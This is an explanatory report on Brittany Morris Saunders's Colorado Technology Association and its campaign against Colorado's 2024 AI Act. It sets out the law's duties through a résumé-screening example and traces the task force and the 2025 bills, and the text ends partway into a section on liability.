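# Brittany Morris Saunders and the Technology Industry's Opposition to Colorado's AI Act

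## Brittany Morris Saunders, her association and the law it opposed

Brittany Morris Saunders became president and chief executive of the Colorado Technology Association (CTA), a trade group for the state's technology companies, in December 2023. Five months later Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, the first broad U.S. state law on discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. The association opposed the law over its breadth, its appeal process and the work of complying with it, and Morris Saunders sat on the legislative task force that studied changes to it.

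### Her career and her post

Before taking the job, she worked in economic development and public affairs. BizWest's *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* gives the fullest account of her career. She was head of economic development for Commerce City, near Denver, and developed the city's first strategic plan for economic development. As a senior vice president at the Downtown Denver Partnership, she oversaw public policy, marketing and economic development for the city center, and she was on the team that created Denver Startup Week. She then became president of Sewald Hanfling, a Denver consulting firm, where she led public affairs projects on the redevelopment of the 16th Street Mall, a possible Colorado bid for the Winter Olympics and Adams County's response to COVID-19. Her last job before the association was head of community affairs at Amazon.

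At CTA she succeeded Frannie Matthews, who had led it for five years. On December 11, 2023, she began her first task, a four-year strategic plan. In *Metro Moves*, a business column in The Denver Gazette, Huspeni quoted an endorsement from John Hickenlooper, the U.S. senator and former governor, who called the moment "an inflection point for Colorado technology."

It is unconfirmed whether she still holds the post. In August 2026, the staff list on the Colorado Technology Association's *About* page included neither her nor any other president or chief executive. This is only weak evidence that she has left, and no announcement of her departure or of a successor has been found. The same list includes Sewald Hanfling, the firm she once led, as the association's government affairs consultant.

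### Whom she spoke for

CTA is a nonprofit that dates from 1994, according to *Colorado Technology Association*, a company profile on the jobs site Built In. When she took over, it represented more than 300 companies and a network of 18,000 "leaders," according to The Business Times' *Colorado Tech Association names new executive*. It runs events and workforce programs, but it lists policy advocacy first among its activities, and its stated mission includes being "the voice and champion for technology companies of all sizes."

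The Colorado Technology Association's members are technology companies only in a loose sense. Its *Member Directory* includes TikTok, the positioning-technology company Trimble and TriNet, which handles payroll and personnel work for other businesses. In May 2026 its *Board of Directors* page listed executives from Oracle, Accenture, Comcast Business and FirstBank, as well as the chief information officers of the State of Colorado and the City and County of Denver. The 2024 law put duties both on companies that build AI systems and on companies that use them, so an association with software firms and a bank on its board had reason to care about both sets of duties.

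The president's job is to speak for those members. In its ethos statement, the association promises to put their "needs and benefits at the forefront of every decision and action." So when Morris Saunders criticized the law as president, she was presenting the position of an organization whose members expected to bear the law's costs. The criticism may still be right, and she may have agreed with all of it, but her official statements are better evidence of what the association wanted than of her private opinions.

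The association's position is poor evidence of what any particular member thought. A seat on its board does not make the state's chief information officer an opponent of the law, for example. A letter from the association or a statement from an allied business group is also not the same as Brittany Morris Saunders's own testimony.

### The life of the law

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on April 10, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it, with reservations, on May 17. Companies were to comply from February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the state moved that date to June 30, 2026. On May 14, 2026, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which set a compliance date of January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology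 Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in October that the state's draft rules kept the January date. Because the 2024 law was repealed before any company had to comply with it, every claim about what its duties would have cost or prevented is a forecast.

### Which systems and which companies

The central term in the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* is the "high-risk" AI system, which makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. Software that picks songs for a listener is not high-risk, however sophisticated it is.

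A "substantial factor" must come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly includes any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. The law therefore still covers a system when a human makes the final choice, if the AI output was part of the basis for that choice.

The act does not treat a system as high-risk if it is intended for a "narrow procedural task" or if it looks for departures from past decision patterns without replacing a human assessment. It also excludes everyday technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets, databases, spam filters and some chatbots, unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A tool that does neither would not be high-risk anyway, so the list serves mostly as reassurance.

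The law treated insurers as compliant if they were covered by Colorado's existing insurance rules on the same subject. It did the same for banks and credit unions whose regulators already examined them under equivalent or stricter requirements for high-risk AI.

The law targeted algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Those characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, religion, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. The word "unlawful" appears to tie the term to discrimination law, so a statistical difference between groups would not be enough by itself. The definition excluded a company's use of a system only to test it for bias, or only to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity.

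The act defined a developer as a person or company doing business in Colorado that built an AI system or deliberately modified one in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer was a person or company doing business in the state that used a high-risk system. A company could be both, but a developer that kept a system in-house didn't have to write the documentation required for outside customers.

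### The duty of care

The law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers, defined as Colorado residents, from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developers' duty covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses.

Courts judge reasonable care after the fact, so a company can't be sure in advance that it has met the standard. The legislature softened this with a rebuttable presumption. If the attorney general sued a company that had met the law's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had added, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care. The attorney general could still win, but would need evidence to overcome that presumption. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's enforcement actions, so it didn't help an employer facing a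 claim under another discrimination law.

### A hiring example

A hypothetical example makes the specific requirements easier to follow. A Colorado employer with 200 employees buys software to rank résumés. One thousand people apply, all Colorado residents. Recruiters use the ranking to keep 100 applicants and reject 900. The software is high-risk because its ranking is a recommendation that serves as a basis for employment decisions. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

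The vendor's main obligation would have been to inform its customer. It would have had to give the employer:

- a statement of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- a summary of the kind of data behind the system, and of how the vendor checked that data for bias
- the system's known or foreseeable limitations, including risks of discrimination
- an account of how the vendor had tested the system and what it had done to reduce those risks
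- instructions on how to use the rankings, how not to use them and how a person should monitor them.

If the vendor knew that its software marked down résumés with long gaps, and that this might unlawfully disadvantage women who had left work to raise children, it would have had to tell the employer about that risk, though it could have withheld trade secrets. It would also have had to supply, as far as feasible, what the employer needed for its own impact assessment, and to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If the vendor's testing later showed that the ranking had probably caused discrimination, or if the employer sent it a credible report that it had, the vendor would have had at most 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew to be using the system.

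The employer would have needed a risk management program that set out the process for finding and reducing discrimination risks and who was responsible for it. The program would have had to be reasonable given the employer's size, the sensitivity of its data, and a recognized standard such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The employer would also have needed an impact assessment when it deployed the software, another at least every year, and another within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. Each assessment would have covered the software's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, its input data and outputs, its performance measures, and the monitoring after deployment.

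An employer could cover several comparable systems with one assessment, hire an outside contractor to do the work, or use an assessment it had prepared under another law if that assessment was reasonably similar. The employer still had to review the software every year for signs of discrimination, keep its assessments for at least three years after it stopped using the system, and describe on its website which high-risk systems it used and what information it collected.

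All 1,000 applicants would have been entitled to a notice, before any decision, that a high-risk system would play a part in it. The notice had to explain in plain language what the system was and what it was for, and give the employer's contact details. It could largely have been standard text, since the law did not prohibit the employer from showing the same notice to everyone who opened the application form.

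The employer owed each of the 900 rejected applicants the principal reason or reasons for the decision, including how and how far the ranking had contributed, what type of data the system had processed and where the data came from. A form letter could cover some of this, but the reasons would differ between applicants. The employer also had to give each applicant a chance to correct wrong personal data and to appeal, with human review "if technically feasible." The right to appeal had one exception, for cases where an appeal would not serve the consumer's interest, for instance because delay might endanger the person's life, which would be unlikely in hiring.

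The employer would thus have had to offer 900 rejected applicants an appeal, but would have heard only the appeals they filed. It would have had 45 to decide if one applicant in twenty had appealed, and 450 if half had. The law set no deadline for deciding an appeal and no test for when to reverse a decision, so the effort per appeal is as uncertain as the number of appeals. If the employer discovered that the ranking had caused discrimination, it too would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

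An employer with 40 people could have skipped the risk management program, the impact assessments and the website statement, because the law exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees if they met certain conditions. They could not train the system on their own data, they had to use it as the developer intended, and they had to pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had given them. The exemption removed most of the internal paperwork but almost nothing that applicants would have seen. The small employer would still have owed the duty of care, the 1,000 notices, the 900 explanations, the opportunities to correct and appeal, and the report to the attorney general.

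### Enforcement

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant who never got an explanation could complain to that office but could not sue under the act. SB 24-205 sets no fines of its own. It made a violation a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's general consumer protection law. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a court treated each missing explanation in the hiring example as a separate violation, the maximum would be 900 times $20,000, or $18 million. That maximum is a poor guide to what an attorney general would actually seek.

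A company had a defense if it could prove that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. This defense was narrower than an opportunity to cure, which gives a company time to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. The 2024 law did not provide that opportunity, so an employer that first learned of its mistake from the attorney general had no guaranteed time to correct it.

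## The objections to the 2024 law: scope, appeals and compliance duties

Officially, the Colorado Technology Association wanted to amend SB 24-205. FastDemocracy's bill tracker page *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the association's lobbying position as "Amending" from April 18, 2024, eight days after the bill's introduction. It also lists the Consumer Technology Association, a national group with the same initials, as "Opposing." The national group asked Governor Polis for a veto, according to The Gazette's *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill, say it will hurt*. The difference between amending and opposing meant less by mid-May, when the Colorado association sent Polis a letter that attacked both the process and the text.

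### Who spoke for the association

It is unclear whether Morris Saunders testified on the bill. The association was among several groups that asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for amendments on April 24, 2024, but The Colorado Sun did not name its speaker, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2024) for that hearing has no witness list. For the House committee hearing on May 4, the General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists two speakers for the association, Jon Nordmark of Iterate AI and Patrick Geselbracht of the consulting firm Slalom, who both asked for amendments. It does not list Morris Saunders.

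The association's letter to Polis is dated May 16, the day before he signed the bill. The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted the letter without naming a signatory, so it is evidence of the association's position but not of Brittany Morris Saunders's own words. Seven months later, the association, the national trade group TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce produced a much more detailed document, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), which gives a reason for each amendment they wanted.

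### The speed of the bill

The letter to Polis, as The Colorado Sun quoted it, described a "rushed" process in which the industry had hardly any chance to test or comment on the bill. The reasoning is that companies need to check the technical rules they must follow, that legislators left too little time for this, and that the act therefore probably contains untested requirements.

The dates support the complaint about time. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill went from introduction to final passage in 28 days, and the House had it for only the last five. The American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a letter from sixteen organizations that did not include Colorado's CTA, added that the sponsors were trying to keep the text identical to a Connecticut bill. People in Colorado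 therefore often had to watch the Connecticut amendments to learn what would change in their own bill a week or two later. The Connecticut bill then failed, leaving Colorado to proceed alone.

At the April hearing, Senator Rodriguez answered that the late start date left another year for "tweaks." He compared the bill to the state's privacy law, although that law took three years to develop. The Governor's Office of Information Technology had suggested convening a task force before writing the bill.

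I think Rodriguez's answer works for compliance, since no company had to follow an untested text immediately. It works less well for planning, because companies had to prepare for requirements that Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, expected to change. The rushed process also didn't favor one side, since the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, testified against the bill in the House and the ACLU of Colorado asked for amendments. The rush is a good reason to recheck the law, but it doesn't show which provisions are wrong.

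### Whether the law covered all software

The association also objected that the definition of AI could cover all software. The act defined an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or recommendations. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024) used the same definition. The word "infers" arguably excludes programs that only follow fixed rules, but it is hard to say where inference begins. *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, a letter from the allied trade group Chamber of Progress, made a similar point about consumer software.

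The breadth of the definition had limited effect, though, because most of the law's duties did not depend on it. The Public Interest Coalition's *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, a presentation for thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups, pointed out that the general term determined the scope of only one duty, which required companies to tell people that they were interacting with an AI system if this wasn't obvious. The other main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems. In the hiring example, the employer's spam filter might count as AI without creating any duties, and a chatbot on its careers page would need at most a label. Only the résumé software would trigger the notices, assessments and appeals.

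The complaint about vagueness is stronger when it concerns which systems count as "high-risk." The act excluded systems that perform a "narrow procedural task" but did not define the phrase. Consumer Reports (2025) objected to the same gap for the opposite reason, fearing that companies would use the phrase to avoid disclosure.

The December proposals would have clarified some of these boundaries, for example by limiting employment decisions to those with a significant effect on hiring, promotion, termination or pay. But they would also have made the law much narrower. One amendment excluded any system intended to "perform a preparatory task" for an assessment. A vendor could argue that ranking résumés only prepares for the recruiters' own assessment, even if the recruiters never open the bottom 900 files, and the hiring example might then fall outside the law entirely. Another amendment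 exempted every creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would have removed most lenders from a law that expressly covers lending.

The defenders' main evidence for a broad test came from New York City, which requires employers to commission and publish bias audits of some hiring software. Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination, privacy and consumer groups* (2024) described a study from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab that found compliance was low because companies had generally concluded that the city's narrow definitions excluded their tools. The coalition argued that outsiders cannot challenge that conclusion because they usually don't know that the company uses the software.

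This is good evidence against a test that depends on how much weight a manager gave to a score, because only the company can see that weight. It is weaker evidence against a shorter list of decisions, because a rejected applicant knows that the decision was about a job.

### Appeals from any adverse decision

In its letter, the association argued that consumers would not know whether algorithmic discrimination had caused a decision, so they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse." It said these appeals would burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in Colorado.

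The association read the provision correctly. To appeal, an applicant needed only an adverse decision arising from a high-risk system, and did not have to allege discrimination. The burden would have depended on the appeal rate, which nobody knows. If each appeal in the hiring example took a recruiter half an hour, a 5% rate would mean 45 appeals and 22.5 hours of work, or about three working days for one person. A 50% rate would mean 450 appeals and 225 hours, or nearly six weeks.

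The higher figure would be a serious cost to an employer that bought the software to save time. Yet even if all 900 rejected applicants appealed, the reviews would take 450 hours, against 500 hours for giving all 1,000 applications the same half hour without any software. Appeals could use up most of the saving, but would not by themselves make hiring slower than it was before. (This assumes that an appeal takes no longer than a first careful reading. It could take longer if applicants sent new evidence.)

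The claim about developers is harder to support. The law required employers to hear appeals, so this duty would affect developers only if it made employers less willing to buy from them.

The best argument for appeals is that they can correct ordinary mistakes. Consumer Reports and its allies wrote in *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* that people often have no recourse when an algorithm rejects them using incorrect data. If software fails to read an applicant's degree, the applicant may not have suffered discrimination, but a recruiter could fix the mistake in minutes. The association's own premise also supports an open right of appeal. If applicants cannot tell whether discrimination occurred, requiring them to prove it first would shut out many of the people the law was meant to help. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024),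 the thirteen groups urged legislators to keep the right to appeal to a human decision-maker.

In December, the three business groups proposed replacing appeals with a way to report concerns to the attorney general, who could look for trends across companies and industries that no single applicant could see, but would not reopen anyone's application. The new wording also appears to drop the explanation of reasons and the chance to correct data, though the accompanying notes mention only the appeal. If so, the applicant with the unread degree would have had no way under the act to find the mistake or get it fixed. The groups did not propose limiting appeals to people who could point to an error or give some other specific reason, which would have reduced the workload and still helped that applicant.

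### Documents, reports and time to correct mistakes

The May letter called many of the requirements "vague and very broad," and the December document identified them. It argued that companies would have to produce redundant paperwork, predict risks they could not know about and report themselves to the authorities, and that even those acting in good faith would face penalties for technical failures under a new law.

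The three groups argued persuasively that repeating an impact assessment every year was unnecessary for a system that had not materially changed. The employer in the hiring example would learn little from assessing the same software twice. But the groups also wanted to cap assessments at one a year. Under that cap, if the vendor changed the ranking method a month after the annual assessment, the employer could use the new version for eleven months before assessing it.

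They also wanted to limit developers' duties to "known" risks and drop the "reasonably foreseeable" ones. A company can establish what it knew more easily than what it should have foreseen. But a vendor that never tests its software for bias knows of very few risks, so the change would have favored vendors that tested the least.

The groups wrote that requiring a company to report its own discrimination "may be legally problematic." They did not explain why, but a rejected applicant might use such a report as evidence in a lawsuit under another discrimination law. They proposed that the attorney general get documents only on request, and only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

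It is unclear where the reasonable cause would come from. The proposals relied partly on consumer complaints, but the association had argued against appeals on the ground that consumers cannot tell whether they have suffered discrimination. Enough complaints might still reveal a pattern, though a company's own discovery of discrimination would be much better evidence.

The three groups' request for an opportunity to cure was simpler. The attorney general would have had to send a notice describing the violation, and could sue only if the company had not corrected it within 90 days. The groups noted that earlier versions of the bill had contained such a provision. An employer that forgot to send its 900 explanations could send them late with little harm. But if a ranking was discriminatory, someone else would have the job by the time of the notice, and the proposal did not explain how a company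 could cure that. A company might also put off complying until a notice arrived.

The coalition wanted to narrow even the existing defense for companies that find and fix their own violations. Its version would have covered only inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have discovered. An employer that omitted 900 explanations through a clerical error would not qualify. Neither side's draft distinguished a late form from a discriminatory decision, which seems to me the most important distinction here.

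Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, by contrast told The Colorado Sun that the law's enforcement provisions were "very weak," that its small business exemption was far too broad and that its trade secret exemption left companies room for "mischief." He still thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for. The coalition later asked that local district attorneys be allowed to enforce the law and that consumers be allowed to sue.

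Scherer and the association could both be right, because a law with long lists of duties and a single enforcer can be expensive to comply with but cost little to ignore.

### The governor's reservations and the promise to revise

Polis shared much of the association's worry. In his signing letter of May 17, 2024, he wrote that he was signing "with reservations" and warned of a "complex compliance regime," as The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reported. He thought a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quoted him asking industry leaders and others to use the time before the law's start date to "fine tune the provisions."

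On June 13, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez jointly promised to revise the law by narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones, focusing on developers instead of the smaller companies that use their products, and replacing proactive disclosure with investigations after the fact. They were also open to delaying the law. They promised to make "clear" that the consumer's right to appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general, which would have changed the act, since it required the company itself to hear appeals.

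Within a month of the signing, the law's sponsor had moved much closer to the association's position on scope, appeals and reporting. But the three officials could not bind the legislature, and the consumer and labor groups had not agreed to any of it.

### The AI Impact Task Force

The legislature assigned the formal review to a 26-member task force through House Bill 24-1468, which Governor Polis signed on June 6. Legislative leaders chose eighteen of the members, and Polis chose only six. The other two seats went to the attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees. Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor of the 2024 law, was vice chair.

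The industry members included Morris Saunders, Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and Nordmark, who had testified for the association in May. The public-interest members included Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO. It is unclear which seat Morris Saunders held. House Speaker Julie McCluskie gave all seven of her seats to other people (McCluskie, 2024), so the governor or another legislative leader must have appointed Morris Saunders. The act reserved one seat for an industry association and another for a representative of small technology businesses, and she would have qualified for either.

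Champoux (2024) presented the three business groups' amendments in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* on December 20, 2024. The slides began with the June statement, which made the amendments look like a way to keep promises the officials had already made. Scherer and Gedye presented the other side's case the same day, and both sides also sat on the body that heard them.

No remarks by Morris Saunders have turned up in the task force's records. The Colorado General Assembly's index of the 2024 meetings lists no paper under her name, and an account of the last meeting in the newsletter Byte Back attributes nothing to her. The proposals are therefore the association's. She later made one of the requests in her own name, telling Rocky Mountain Voice after the 2025 session that the association was focused on moving the start date "to at least 2027."

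### How far the task force agreed

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (February 2025) sorted the disputed issues into four levels of agreement. The highest level, apparent consensus, covered a "handful of relatively minor" changes that the task force did not name. The business groups' main proposals fell into the other three.

| Proposal of December 2024 | Grade given to the issue in February 2025 |
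|---|---|
| Define consequential decisions more narrowly | Achievable with more time |
| Exempt more kinds of systems | Achievable with more time |
| Reduce developers' documentation | Achievable with more time |
| Require impact assessments at most once a year | Achievable with more time |
| Tie algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing law | Depends on changes elsewhere in the law |
| Give the attorney general information only on request | Depends on changes elsewhere in the law |
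| Treat compliance with the act as meeting the duty of care | Firm disagreement |
| Replace appeals with reports to the attorney general | Firm disagreement |
| Allow 90 days to cure a violation | Firm disagreement |
| Protect all "confidential or proprietary" information | Firm disagreement |
| Limit the attorney general's rule-making | Firm disagreement |
| Start on February 1, 2027 | Firm disagreement |

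The grades applied to the issues, not to the business groups' wording. Members could agree, for instance, that the act should define consequential decisions more precisely, without accepting the groups' proposed definition. There was also firm disagreement over the meaning of "substantial factor," which largely determined the law's scope, and the business groups had not settled on a proposal for it.

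A January 30, 2025 draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025) listed trade secrets, rule-making and timing as issues on which agreement was achievable. The task force met for the last time the next day, and the published report listed all three as points of firm disagreement. At that meeting, according to Byte Back, industry advocates warned that disclosure could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries. Public-interest members replied that the requirements were meant to check for discrimination and would not give secrets to competitors.

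The history of the trade secret exemption helps explain the deadlock. According to the Public Interest Coalition, the original bill let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary." Consumer and labor groups refused, and the compromise protected only trade secrets and required companies to tell consumers when they withheld something. In December the business groups asked for the broader wording back. The coalition replied that if legislators reopened the question, it would push to remove the exemption completely. It also said that if they reopened the definition of covered systems, it would push for a broader one, using wording from California and Texas.

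The task force made no substantive recommendations on issues where there was firm disagreement and asked policymakers and interest groups to keep talking. Rodriguez assured the members that the legislature would eventually amend the law.

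## The 2025 bills: liability, amendment and delay

Rodriguez introduced his promised amendment, Senate Bill 25-318, on April 28, 2025, nine days before the legislature adjourned. It contained several changes the business groups had requested in December, but Morris Saunders testified against it on May 5. If the bill failed, the stricter 2024 law would take effect on February 1, 2026.

### What SB 25-318 would have changed

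As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have repealed the duty of care and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It would have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, required only one impact assessment a year, and delayed most of the remaining duties until January 1, 2027. Notices to consumers would have started in May 2026, but the attorney general could not have enforced any part of the law before 2027.

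Smaller employers would have gained the most. The bill would have raised the limit for the small-employer exemption from 50 employees to 500, before lowering it to 250 in 2028 and 100 in 2029, and would have freed these employers from correcting data and hearing appeals. Another exemption covered software that companies used only to recruit outside candidates. Under that exemption, the 200-person employer in the hiring example would have owed its applicants no notices, explanations or appeals until April 2030, if it met conditions such as using the software as the vendor intended. After that, a rejected applicant could have appealed only over incorrect data or unlawful information or inferences, and only until someone else filled the last opening.

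Other provisions were stricter than the 2024 law. Impact assessments had to cover possible violations of labor, privacy and consumer protection law as well as discrimination. The notice before a decision had to explain how the system evaluated a person, and a company that could not give accurate explanations could not use the system.

The bill also narrowed the defense for companies that find and fix their own violations. They would have had seven days after discovering a violation to fix it. The business groups had wanted 90 days, counted from a warning by the attorney general. The defense would have covered only inadvertent violations that involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. An employer that forgot to send explanations to 900 applicants would have met the numerical limit but might have failed the negligence test.

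Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO told the committee that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted", but that figure looks too high. Of the twelve December proposals in the table above, the bill clearly adopted four: annual assessments, the link to existing discrimination law, information for the attorney general only on request, and relief from the duty of care. It partly adopted another five, including narrower appeals and a later start. It left out the 90-day cure period, broader secrecy and limits on rule-making. This count is rough because the proposals were not equally important, but the industry won considerably more than it lost.

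### Why she opposed it

Morris Saunders told the committee that Colorado remained the only state with such a law. She said this worried the association because of the state's competitiveness, "but even more so from a technical and implementation perspective." The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that she asked legislators to "please extend this out to the end of next year," meaning the end of 2026. Rodriguez then asked her whether the bill was an improvement. She replied that the association had put that question to its board and did not take an opposed position lightly. If the board had thought the bill was better, she said, the position would have been "amend."

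Her answer gives the board's verdict but not its reasons, and none of her quoted testimony names a provision. The short delay Rodriguez was offering by then may be part of the explanation. According to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*, he hinted at the start of the hearing that he would drop all the bill's changes and only delay the 2024 law from February to April. Ten extra weeks would have done little for companies that wanted until 2027. But the board had presumably judged the bill as introduced, so the short delay can't be the whole explanation.

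The size of the association's members may also have mattered. Companies such as Oracle and Comcast, whose executives appeared on its board list a year later, were far too large to qualify for the new exemptions, except during one year when the hiring exemption had no size limit. The stricter notices and the seven-day limit would have applied to them.

The association took a harder line than some of its allies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists Morris Saunders and three other speakers for the association as opposed, along with the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked only for amendments, and Forseth was neutral.

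TechNet's Ruthie Barko raised more specific objections. According to The Sum & Substance, she complained that "substantial factor" was still ambiguous, that seven days was too short and that the bill did not exempt fraud-detection systems. The bill did list anti-fraud tools among its exclusions, but the exclusion did not apply if a tool made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association pointed to this qualifier and warned that the bill would cover every approved or denied card transaction. That was probably an overstatement, since a decision was consequential only if it significantly affected the consumer, but a bank could reasonably worry about which decisions would qualify.

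Technology companies disagreed about the bill. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of Honor and a member of the task force, called it a "last minute, poorly executed patch." Kelly Kinnebrew, a Boulder psychologist who had built an AI platform and testified against the 2024 law, called the bill's exemptions for startups "important improvements," according to Richard, in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado's AI law as Congress weighs ban*.

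### How the bill and the delay both failed

Colorado's attorney general, who would have to enforce the law, also wanted more time. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay unless legislators could fix it before the session ended. He argued that developers, who design products for expected uses, should do the impact assessments, and that deployers might start by simply disclosing that they used AI. He warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. His testimony supported Morris Saunders on delaying the law, but his proposal would have shifted work from the association's members that use AI to those that build it.

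Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then proposed delaying the 2024 law until January 1, 2027, almost exactly what Morris Saunders had requested. The committee's four Democrats defeated his amendment, 4–3. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, and the committee agreed, 5–2, ending the bill. Rodriguez said that neither side was happy with it. The association had helped to defeat the bill, but the 2024 law, which it also disliked, was still due to take effect in February.

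Later that day Polis, Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, Senator Michael Bennet and Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen wrote to the legislature to ask for a delay until January 2027. They argued that "it is clear that more time is needed" (quoted in Draplin, 2025, *Lawmakers make no revisions to Colorado artificial intelligence law*). All six were Democrats, so the demand for delay no longer came only from industry or Republicans.

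On May 6, supporters of a delay tried to add it to SB 25-322, an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office that had to pass a preliminary vote by midnight. Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved the amendment, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law in the House, proposed a shorter delay, to April 14, 2026, but lost. The House approved the longer delay on a voice vote but still had to adopt a report on the evening's work. Titone talked about amendments to that report until 11:59 p.m., and the bill died, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025).

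### Two bills in the special session

Polis called the legislature back on August 21, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and also asked it to take up the AI law. Two of the four AI bills had only Republican sponsors and little chance of passing, according to MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law* (2025). The contest was between Rodriguez and Titone's SB 25B-004, the "Sunshine Act," and HB 25B-1008, which Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, also a Democrat, sponsored in the House. Both bills would have replaced the 2024 law.

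| | SB 25B-004 as introduced | HB 25B-1008 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Tell people how a system influences an important decision about them | Tell people when they are dealing with AI and not a human |
| Responsibility for discrimination | Developer and deployer each liable for the whole harm, with an exception for misuse | Developer also subject to the state's anti-discrimination act |
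| Start | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) dropped the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments and appeals. But it covered any system that helped inform a decision and had no exemption for small businesses. In the hiring example, the employer would have had to give all 1,000 applicants, including the successful ones, a list of up to twenty personal characteristics that most influenced their ranking. Applicants could have seen and corrected their data, but could not have demanded that a person reconsider the result.

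The Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1008* (2025) would have required much less disclosure. Its duty for developers would have applied to systems that converse with people and that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a human. It would probably not have covered software that ranks résumés without conversing with applicants.

On August 21 Morris Saunders testified on SB 25B-004, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) records her as asking for amendments. It does not record her words, so the changes she wanted are unknown. Her position was milder than in May, although this bill covered more systems and added a new form of liability. But asking for amendments did not mean she supported the bill. The 2024 law was due to take effect in just over five months, so she had reason not to oppose a bill that could still be amended to delay it. AARP, the ACLU of Colorado,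 Consumer Reports and the Colorado AFL-CIO supported the bill, which the committee advanced 4–3.

No statement of the Colorado Technology Association's position on HB 25B-1008 has been found. Among its allies, TechNet's Andrew Wood called the bill "a big step in the right direction," according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of 'non-human' nature* (2025). The Colorado Chamber's technology committee, another ally, wanted amendments to both bills, according to the chamber's *Tech Alliance Takes Positions on AI Legislation in 2025 Special Session* (2025).

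### Who answers for discrimination

The two sides disagreed most about who should be liable, and for how much, when an employer's use of a vendor's software leads to unlawful discrimination.

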